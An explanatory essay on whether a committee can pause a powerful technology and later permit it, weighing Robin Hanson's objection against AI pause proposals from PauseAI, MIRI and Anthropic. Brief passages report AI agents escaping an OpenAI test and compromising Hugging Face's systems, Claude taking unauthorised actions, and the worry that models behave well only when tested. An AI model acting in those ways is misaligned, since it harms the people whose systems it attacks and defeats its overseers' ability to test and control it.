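# Institutions that can pause a powerful technology and later permit its use

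## What it means to pause a technology and later permit it

A pause on a technology, also called a moratorium, is a stop to its development or use that is intended to be temporary. Scientists and companies have adopted some pauses voluntarily, and governments have ordered others. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and some employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have called for a pause on the most advanced AI until people know how to build it safely, or for the means to arrange such a pause. This requires an institution that can pause the technology and later permit it.

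In the summer of 2026 the economist Robin Hanson objected that "we have not seen a committee empowered to wait until a change seems good" and only then allow it. He wrote that people have blocked big changes and outside forces have later unblocked some of them, but that the committees themselves have typically kept blocking.

Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. His faculty page, *Robin D Hanson*, lists health policy, regulation and formal political theory as his main fields. He has also written about AI for many years, and a 2013 book collects his debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

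His post replied to people who want AI paused, a cause that was in the news that summer. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and then restored access in stages by July 1, as the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. The pause campaigner Liron Shapira thought the government's reasons were "boneheaded" but was pleased with the order. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira argued that it set a precedent by showing that a government can pause AI. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international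 effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" AI that automates AI research.

### The parts of Hanson's claim

An institution must meet four requirements to count against Hanson. It must be a body of identifiable people who decide under some rule. It must have authority to stop the change, which rules out an advisory panel that can only recommend waiting. It must wait until it has made a finding about the change, and it must then allow the change to go ahead.

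Two words in Hanson's sentence are open to argument, and one is "change". A city office that issues building permits routinely meets all four requirements, but nobody thinks it refutes Hanson, who was writing about the huge changes of the last few centuries, most of them unprecedented in some respect. A counterexample therefore has to involve a fairly large change. A body that held back a whole class of technology across a large country would be a much better counterexample than one that delayed a single product.

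The word "good" also matters, because a body may ask whether a technology will do good or only whether it is safe enough. Advocates of a pause have proposed both standards. Public figures who signed a 2023 open letter against "giant AI experiments" wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic study of how to regulate dangerous technologies, quotes the letter as a case for caution based on learning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a lower standard, under which governments could lift a halt given "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. A body that applied the lower standard would be a counterexample to Hanson's sentence only on a loose reading, because it would never have found the change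 good.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A stop, voluntary or ordered, that people intend to be temporary | A council closes a beach after a sewage spill |
| Ban | A stop with no planned end | A restaurant forbids smoking indoors |
| Licence | Permission for a named holder to do what the law otherwise forbids, usually on conditions | A driving licence |
| Permitting body | An institution with legal authority to keep a technology stopped and to allow its use | The city office that must approve a new lift before anyone rides in it |
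| Benefit test | A rule that the body may allow a use only if it finds that the expected good justifies the risk | A surgeon operates only if the likely help to the patient justifies the danger |
| Release condition | What someone must show, or the parties must agree, before the body loosens or lifts a pause | The council reopens the beach after two clean water samples in a row |
| Default rule | What happens if the body reaches no decision: the pause continues, or it lapses | A gym membership runs on until the member cancels; a parking permit runs out unless the driver renews it |

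A body can license an activity without testing whether it is beneficial. A driving examiner checks whether the candidate can drive, not whether the town would benefit from another car on the road. Many permitting bodies work the same way, so the existence of licensing is little evidence of a benefit test. Hanson's committee is closer to a surgeon, who considers whether an operation would benefit the patient.

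Release conditions can lift a restriction gradually. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap by a step, while meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently. Both are release conditions as the table defines them. Lawmakers have so far given release conditions little thought. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system and that none fully specifies when operation may resume. Perez mainly studied halting systems already in operation, so the survey is only indirect evidence about pauses on development, but Hanson's objection would lead us to expect this gap.

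The default rule can matter as much as the test. Suppose five governments sit on a council and each has a veto. If a pause continues until all five agree to lift it, one refusal keeps it in place, and a deadlock turns it into a ban that no one voted for. A sunset clause instead ends the pause on a set date unless someone renews it. If renewal requires all five to agree, one refusal lets the pause expire, even with the same members and evidence.

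### Stopping research, development, sale or use

"Pausing a technology" can mean stopping its research, development, sale or use. With a new pesticide, chemists study the compound, a company develops and tests a product, shops sell it and farmers spray it. A government can stop any one of these activities and allow the earlier ones to continue. In AI, research is the search for better methods, often through small experiments. Development is mainly the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Sale means giving customers access to the finished model, and use is what they do with it.

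The order to Anthropic, as the company described it, concerned access to two finished models. Proposals for a pause usually apply earlier, while models are being developed. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a "capability pause" in which one company stops its largest training runs and perhaps also its small-scale research on making models more capable. Its staff move to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Customers would notice little at first. The company would resume training if its pause failed to get other companies to pause too. *Pause For Thought*, an overview of an earlier debate about pausing AI, describes a version enforced by states, which would leave smaller models and new uses of AI either unrestricted or under a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.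 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would allow narrow systems for biology and medicine throughout a halt, and would allow more activities as understanding improved.

The permitting body's job is harder if it pauses development rather than only sale. A body that stops only sale can test a finished product, but one that stops development has to judge something nobody has built, using theory, smaller models and any safety research done in the meantime. It also has to monitor laboratories and data centres as well as shops. The argument for pausing development anyway is that some harm can occur before any sale. A rule about sales would not have covered, for example, an internal test by the company OpenAI in July 2026. Perez notes that AI agents in that test broke out to the open internet, and some seven hundred of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

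### Three ways a pause can turn out

Hanson's sentence also suggests sorting past pauses by whether and how they ended. In one outcome, the permitting body lifts the pause based on its own finding, which Hanson says nobody has seen. In another, something outside the body ends the pause, such as a court, a rival, a war or a new government. In the third, the pause never ends and becomes a ban in practice, whatever people intended.

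Pauses are often lifted for mixed reasons. A regulator may publish a favourable finding after a neighbouring country has gone ahead and while domestic firms are threatening to leave. A new government may replace the members of a committee, and the new members may then find that the evidence has improved. The release of Fable 5 is mixed in a different way. The government that stopped the model let it return after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the trick that worried officials. The government appeared to be acting on evidence, but it disclosed no specific national-security finding, and the dispute was about a hole in a safeguard, which is a different question from whether the model does good.

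Three questions help in judging whether the body itself lifted a pause or outside pressure ended it. Did the body still have the power to continue the pause on the day it ended? Did it state a finding about the technology itself, rather than about the politics or expense of continuing the pause? Would the pause have ended at about the same time without outside pressure? The body counts as having lifted the pause if the first two answers are yes and the third is probably yes. If the third answer is probably no, the pause counts as ended by outside pressure, even if the body signed the order. Lobbying alone is not enough to put a case in that category, since every regulator hears from industry; the pressure must have changed the result or the date. Some cases will stay mixed because the third question asks what would have happened under different conditions.

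When a sunset clause ends a pause, the lapse counts as a decision to permit the technology only if members reviewed the evidence and let the pause end, not if they failed to agree on renewing it. A partial release counts only for the uses it covers. Slowing a technology is also different from stopping it. When a reader asked Hanson for an example of a change blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear energy. Several countries run dozens of reactors each, but he replied that the potential was vastly larger. That may be so, but it means regulators and opponents held the technology below its potential, not that they paused it indefinitely.

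The third outcome, a pause that never ends, is hard to distinguish from a pause that is still under way. It helps to know how long the pause has lasted and whether anyone is still looking at the evidence. A long pause doesn't always mean that the institution failed, since a committee told to wait until a technology seems good should wait forever if the technology really is too dangerous. An endless pause supports Hanson's objection when the body refused to lift it after the release condition was met, when nobody had set a condition, or when nobody was checking whether the condition had been met.

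### Frontier models, training compute and superintelligence

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in June 2026. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, so many proposals define what they would stop by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute appeals to regulators because it requires many specialised chips, which are easier to find than ideas. But it is an imperfect measure, because the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold a year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a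 fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models. Finke says that a cap on compute would slow AI without pausing it. The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

### What the two sides disagree about

Writers disagree most directly over whether pauses get lifted. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that if AI development stopped, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) expects the reverse, because AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that would be difficult to restart once investors were scared off. This worry is separate from Hanson's, which is about committees. If wolajacy is right, a permitting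 body could do its job perfectly and still find few companies able to use its permission.

People also disagree about whether anyone can judge benefit in advance. Finke argues that conditions that track the real danger tend to be hard to check, and that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition's wording whatever its purpose. Even a body with a good test can permit something harmful or withhold something useful. Which mistake regulators usually make, and how much harm each one does, are partly factual questions. Grace regards the stakes of too much AI regulation as "minuscule" compared with those of too little.

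One purpose of a pause is to learn more about a technology before permitting it. If people learn about the technology mainly by using it, as Hanson believes they do with AI, a committee that waits will know little more at the end of the pause than at the beginning. *Technology Speed Limits* treats learning by doing and learning by waiting as separate processes. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can undo the technology, while learning by waiting delays benefits that people want soon. How much people can learn about AI from each process is an empirical question.

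Finally, enforcing a worldwide pause requires verification, meaning ways for the parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that control over chips, computing clusters and their supply chains could make a pause enforceable. Whether people should tolerate the necessary powers, which Hanson calls "scary huge", is a separate question. Ana Maria Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports the same dispute at a conference panel in November 2026. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on training frontier models, and Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

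## The case that pauses do not end by decision

Hanson's remark about committees is one step in a longer argument against pausing AI. Other sceptics have argued for some of the steps in more detail than he did. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Regions that blocked big changes have, on average, fared badly. (Empirical)
2. Committees with the power to block a change have typically gone on blocking it, and where a block ended, outside forces ended it. (Empirical)
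3. A body that paused AI would not get the evidence it was waiting for, because nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe and people learn to control a technology mainly by using it. (A prediction, based partly on an empirical claim about earlier technologies)
4. Lifting the pause would look more dangerous every year, because cheaper computing power and better methods would accumulate in the meantime. (Prediction)
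5. Keeping the pause in force worldwide would take powers that no global regulator has held, and more of them each year as AI became cheaper. (Empirical about past regulators, otherwise a prediction)
6. People who want a pause should therefore have to show that AI is unusually dangerous compared with earlier big changes. (A judgement about who bears the burden of proof)

History can refute the empirical steps. The predictions have to be judged by the mechanisms behind them, since nobody has yet paused AI worldwide.

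### The record of blocked changes

Hanson accepts that each big change probably did risk huge losses, and his main reason for allowing them anyway is how badly regions have done when they refused. His post doesn't list those regions or measure how they fared. *AI risk again* (Hanson, 2023) offers nuclear power as its main example and adds that vague fears had led regulators to stop progress on "many other promising techs", which it doesn't name. The first step is therefore an empirical claim that Hanson has asserted more than demonstrated.

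The 2023 essay also explains why the losses might be permanent. Hanson fears that progress is more fragile than supporters of a pause tend to assume, and that some of it would never arrive, rather than arriving a few years late. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a pause on AI now to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies too. A commenter answered that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, people would keep adapting it to robots and other uses, and the economy would still grow by more than 5% a year. The essay's author doubted this. The size of the loss depends on whether a pause stops only the development of new models or also the use of existing ones.

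A reader of Hanson's post raised the separate problem that the record may be biased. Suppose people oppose ten changes and are right about three. If being right helps them win, they get those three blocked everywhere, and the other seven go ahead and mostly turn out well. A historian who looks only at the seven will conclude that the opponents were nearly always wrong. Comparing regions avoids some of this bias, because it includes changes that one region blocked and another allowed. But it leaves out changes that every region blocked, which are the cases most like a global pause.

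### Why a temporary measure might last

In *The permanent pause?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen applied the old Washington saying that "in politics there is nothing so permanent as the temporary" to that year's open letter against "giant AI experiments". The signers called for new regulators, an auditing system and well-funded institutions to handle economic disruption. Cowen asked how long this would take, and how well the signers expected Congress to handle even basic foreign policy. He found no sign in the letter of public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people who respond to incentives. In this short post, he offers a rule of thumb but does not count how many temporary measures have lasted.

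Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) describes three ways a pause could become permanent. Governments could write an indefinite pause into law. They could order a short one and keep extending it, as Germany did with a three-month halt on nuclear power in 2011. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. In each case, workers who fear for their jobs, or people who prefer things as they are, may defend a pause that safety researchers began. The state of safety research may then have little effect on whether the pause ends.

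Security agencies can also gain an interest in keeping a restriction. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that has worked on internet policy for two decades, recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s. The government then tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians so that it could keep spying.

Hanson's own explanation, in another 2026 post, is that regulation works best on concrete examples of things going wrong, in a world where technology and social arrangements are stable. Where those could change greatly, regulation tends to block the change. He thinks AI fails both conditions, because the fears are broad and the technology is moving fast. He also objected to the word "pause" because it implies that reliable solutions are near. If they aren't, rules that last as long as regulators express concern could last a very long time.

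Barnett's claim is weaker than Hanson's because it allows that some pauses end. Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that hardened into bans and those that were quickly lifted, such as the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite AI pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Advanced AI here means AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

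### Evidence that never arrives

Barnett thought a temporary pause would be extended by default if companies had to prove their systems safe. Many people who worry about AI fear that a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. If so, a model that passes every test may be safe or may be behaving well only because it is being tested, and repeating the same kind of test won't reveal which. Proof would need a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Without one, Barnett did not expect anyone to meet the standard in six months, and doubted that anyone would in decades, "or perhaps even centuries".

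Most of this argument depends on the word "prove". Governments could set a lower standard, such as the "justified confidence" that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes, and a permitting body could then reach a favourable finding without solving interpretability. One commenter on Barnett's essay suggested that experts could find AI safe in particular situations and allow those uses first. Barnett answered that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until it ends. That is a fair reading of the 2023 letter, but it doesn't show that a better-designed pause would fail to end by decision.

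The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would also damage the research it was meant to make time for. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. A pause would interrupt this process by confining safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, which Belrose thought people could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked mainly on theory. Little of that theory, in Belrose's view, applied to the systems that companies later built.

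Hanson makes a similar point about control in *AI risk again*, noting that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. Reason (2023) quotes him asking why anyone would design controls for future AIs "before we know much about those failure modes". Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, apply this to institutions. They say people can design institutions for a technology only if they understand it from building and deploying it.

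Some of these arguments are now dated. A pause that began in late 2026 would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4, so they would have much more to study than Belrose assumed. In 2023 Hanson could also say that chatbots were quite unlike the capable agents with their own plans that people feared. Since then, agents have broken out of an OpenAI test and attacked another company. This is the kind of concrete failure that Hanson wanted regulators to wait for, but sceptics do not see such failures as a reason to pause. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, responded to a loss of control during testing by calling for better test environments.

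### The overhang

A pause may also become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasts, because computing power and know-how build up while nobody may use them to train larger models. Writers on AI call this buildup an "overhang". Belrose explains how it would form, and Barnett explains why it could keep a pause from ending.

Suppose governments stop all training runs above a certain size. Chip makers would keep improving their chips, because most proposals for a pause don't restrict hardware. Graphics chips have many uses besides AI, which makes it politically hard to stop work on them. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy in these chips doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

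Meanwhile, researchers would find ways to get better results from the same amount of computing, often through small experiments that the pause still allowed. Barnett cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends held for three years, the gain would be about 2.3-fold from hardware and 16-fold from better methods. A company with an unchanged budget could then train a model as if it had about 37 times as much computing power as when the pause began.

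When the pause ends, companies can use the whole gain at once. Without a pause, they would have built several generations of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. They could have found the faults in each generation and used well-tested models to help check the next. After a pause, they might skip straight to the most capable one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from sudden jumps like this.

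Barnett points out that people can foresee the jump. If a committee decides in the third year that a 37-fold jump is too risky, it extends the pause. By the sixth year, the same trends imply a jump of more than a thousandfold, so the committee has a stronger reason to extend the pause again. It could keep extending the pause without being timid, lazy or under anyone's influence, which makes the overhang a more interesting explanation for endless pauses than the usual criticisms of bureaucrats.

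The obvious remedy is to lift the pause slowly, for instance by raising a cap on training compute one step at a time. Belrose replies that companies would still gain computing power faster than they would have without a pause, and doubts that governments would stick to a careful schedule. The size of the overhang also depends on what people do during the pause. If investors abandon AI, as wolajacy expects, chip makers will have less money to improve their products. Governments could also shrink the overhang by restricting chips and small experiments as well as large training runs, but they would need much greater powers to do so.

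### Keeping the pause in force

Even a pause limited to large training runs would need more enforcement over time. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, so the number of firms and countries able to build or rent powerful AI is rising fast. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, that trend could cancel the increase within about a decade. Both writers conclude that a long pause would need something close to a world government, and Barnett fears a police state. When a reader objected that countries had controlled nuclear weapons without a world government, Hanson answered that the ability and materials to make them had always been far scarcer than they are for AI.

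The Internet Governance Project doubts that governments would even agree to a pause. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models, and promised research on the systems this would require. Three days later, the Internet Governance Project replied that the main obstacle was getting rival states to commit, not research. It had learned this from promoting a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. Each state would have reason to cheat on a pause, and the others could not force a large power to comply even if they caught it cheating.

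By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported a coordinated slowdown, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed one, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. Hanson's objection about committees has less force against a slowdown, because nobody has to decide to restart work that never stopped. Getting rivals to commit is still a problem, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

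The sceptics disagree about how a pause would fail, but neither describes a committee studying the evidence and deciding to end it. Belrose expects that some countries would stay out, and that their progress would force the others to lift the pause in a hurry. Barnett describes a pause that governments keep extending. Both could be right, Belrose about a partial pause, where rivals can overtake the countries taking part, and Barnett about a global one, where there are no such rivals.

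### The burden of proof

Belrose argues that because governments don't pause most new technologies, anyone who wants to pause AI must show that the benefits of a pause clearly outweigh its risks. Hanson asks for "concrete reasons" to think AI unusually bad compared with earlier changes. He rejects some of the reasons people give, such as the idea that AIs will merge into a single agent, and thinks others, such as the speed of change, don't set AI apart enough. He would use insurance to deal with lost jobs, and would rely on legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes.

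Some supporters of a pause would require companies to show that a powerful system is safe before releasing it. If Barnett is right that nobody can prove safety, and nobody can prove danger in advance either, then whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. Much therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Barnett found the arguments for expecting one too abstract in 2023, but accepted that a global police state would be better than a catastrophe that was clearly imminent. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the versions governments are most likely to adopt would set safety back.

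Another reader of Hanson's post questioned whether the record of blocked changes is strong enough evidence for his argument. That record comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, which allowed at least a rough comparison. In a global pause, no region would go ahead and show what the others were missing. A region that falls behind its neighbours also loses trade, talent and military strength to them. A world that paused together would not suffer those losses, so the regional record may overstate the harm. The lack of a comparison also strengthens Hanson's other claim, because if outside forces usually end a block, a pause in every country would remove one of the most important of them, a rival that goes ahead and prospers.

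## The cases for pausing AI

Hanson's objection applies much more strongly to some proposals for a pause than to others, because they differ on when a permitting body would be needed. Some proponents want to stop now and work out the release conditions during the pause. Others would first build the means to pause, including ways to check on rivals. Still others would never permit certain kinds of AI, whatever a committee found.

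### The 2023 letter and what followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July. No government imposed a moratorium, although Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety that autumn.

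In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the letter came too early. He says researchers in 2023 would have had no good use for the extra time, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Belrose's objection is similar, but Amodei thinks it no longer applies. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

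### Pause now and settle the release conditions later

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, to approve large training runs and the release of finished models. The agency would allow training beyond the level of GPT-4 only if someone could guarantee that the result was safe. A model would count as beyond that level if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or if people expected it to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI also wants individual countries, above all the United States, to stop without waiting for the treaty.

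PauseAI has therefore outlined a permitting body and a release condition, but it has not settled who would run the agency, how they would vote or what would count as a guarantee. Barnett's argument about proof applies here, and PauseAI accepts its implication that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. A country that stopped before the treaty would have no such agency, so its legislature or an existing regulator would have to decide when to resume.

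Some supporters of a pause defend leaving the conditions for ending it until later. When a house is on fire, they argue, the residents put the fire out before discussing how it started or whether to light the stove again. They also have a practical reason to wait, since people who agree about stopping AI may disagree about its place in society, and many need time to learn about it before they choose. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI have all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. A finding that a new model was safe might satisfy a researcher who fears extinction, but it would not reassure an actor who fears being replaced. If campaigners had to agree on the conditions for ending a pause first, they might never secure one.

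But groups that cannot agree on release conditions beforehand may not agree on them afterwards either. An open-ended pause continues by default, so the group with the most demanding condition could prolong it by refusing to compromise. The comparison with a fire also assumes too much, because the end of the danger from AI may be harder to see than the end of a fire. Hanson's objection applies more strongly to this kind of pause than to any other that has been proposed.

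A better reason for stopping early is that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues this in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If governments agreed to stop only when models approached a dangerous level, they would need to know before a training run finished whether it would cross that level. MIRI's researchers say nobody knows how much training that would take, and that better methods change the answer every year. If AI systems took over AI research, they might produce far more capable successors within months. A pause triggered this way could easily come too late, so MIRI would rather set the limit low, at about a quarter of the computing that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. PauseAI's test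 of expected ability has the same problem, because it also depends on a forecast.

MIRI also thinks delay would make a pause harder to enforce, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them. It considers the present level of risk intolerable by the standards of other fields. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2% to 20% chance of collapse and others more than 90%. He argues that the authorities would close such a bridge immediately.

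However, engineers know how to inspect a bridge and decide when to reopen it. If nobody can tell which training runs are dangerous, that justifies a pause, but it would also justify extending the pause until researchers find a way to tell. MIRI accepts that a halt could last for decades, and that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Its treaty would set up a governing council at the start.

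### Build the means to pause before using it

AI companies say they cannot slow down alone. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer that both of them stopped. Each still does better by carrying on, because it takes the lead if its rival stops and avoids falling behind if its rival doesn't. They end up in a race that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the situation that the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* described. Verification offers a way out, because a laboratory that can see whether its rival has stopped can agree to stop for only as long as the rival does.

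Anthropic's proposal of June 4, 2026 follows this reasoning. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that AI systems may soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. They report that by May, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. The length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months. People still chose most of the research goals, and Favaro and Clark concede that their line counts overstate the gain in productivity. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that faster programming under human supervision is very different from a system that improves itself. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement had since begun across the industry.

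Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but they leave all three open. Recursive self-improvement prompted the proposal, yet they do not say how much of it should trigger a pause.

Favaro and Clark say that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would then slow down or pause too. One laboratory could stop alone now, but that would mainly change which one was ahead. Favaro and Clark admit that verification will be difficult, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and arms-control inspections took decades to develop. The requirement is also easy to block, since Zuckerberg's opposition is enough to leave it unmet if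 Meta counts as near the frontier.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a share listing on June 1, three days before the proposal and shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Telling the public that Claude might soon build its own successor also advertised Claude's abilities to investors. One industry analyst asked whether Anthropic wanted to halt its competitors while it was ahead. Marcus, quoted in Outlook Business, said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the proposal.

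The listing gave Anthropic a reason to exaggerate, but a joint pause could be a good idea whoever proposed it. The company's conduct is better evidence of whether it would stop. In February it dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June the company offered instead to pause jointly with competitors, which is consistent with Kaplan's view. But Anthropic gives up little by making this offer until somebody builds the verification it depends on.

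After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei now asks for less than a pause. In his September essay, he proposes "pacing", under which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's June proposal was for an option to pause, which Amodei does not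 currently want to use.

Even slowing AI development may need China's agreement. Berkowitz, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. In 2025 MIRI estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that estimate still holds, democracies can't provide the year or two Amodei hopes for on their own, unless export controls on chips lengthen their lead.

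Like the Internet Governance Project, Muhammad Amir doubts that China and the United States would commit to a pause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Amir proposes starting with rules that each country has its own reasons to keep, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force. Supporters of preparation could reply that they want to develop verification because the two countries do not trust each other. They can justify the research without knowing whether verification would be good enough, which is a technical question.

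People who want to prepare first assume that a permitting body, or at least an agreed adjudicator, should exist before a pause begins. This gives them a better answer to Hanson than a promise to work one out later, but they have not agreed on who should run it. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press describes several ideas from the industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body, probably with industry funding, modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a company should release a model, and suggests that competitors review one another's. Microsoft's Satya Nadella does not want a handful of companies in control. Competitors would have the expertise to find faults, but they would also profit from blocking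 a rival's model, so they are poorly suited to deciding when to lift a pause.

Some supporters share Hanson's fear. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement promised to fight a permanent pause and the "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates" that might produce one. Before the attack on Hugging Face, Mowshowitz, who endorsed the statement, thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor. He wanted work on better tools to start immediately, because there would be no time to build them once they were needed. MIRI's worry about delay also applies to inspections, since the chips that inspectors must find may spread faster than anyone can design the inspections.

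### Never permit some systems

In 2025 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued against developing AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may far outperform any biologist at that task, but it does only one job and doesn't act on its own, so people can use it as a tool. A system with all three properties could replace people at most kinds of work and would be much harder to control. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools instead, which could still provide many of the benefits people hope to get from AI.

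Apart from safety, one reason for a permanent limit is the enormous power a superintelligence would give its owner, even if it obeyed that owner perfectly. PauseAI considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. If that is right, evidence that the system was controllable would not be enough to justify permitting it.

A permanent limit also leaves no committee for companies to lobby or wear down. Hanson's complaint that committees never lift their blocks doesn't apply, because this limit is meant to be permanent. His warning that regions have fared badly when they refused big changes still fully applies. How much it matters depends largely on how much of AI's benefit would require a system with all three properties, and how much people could get from tools.

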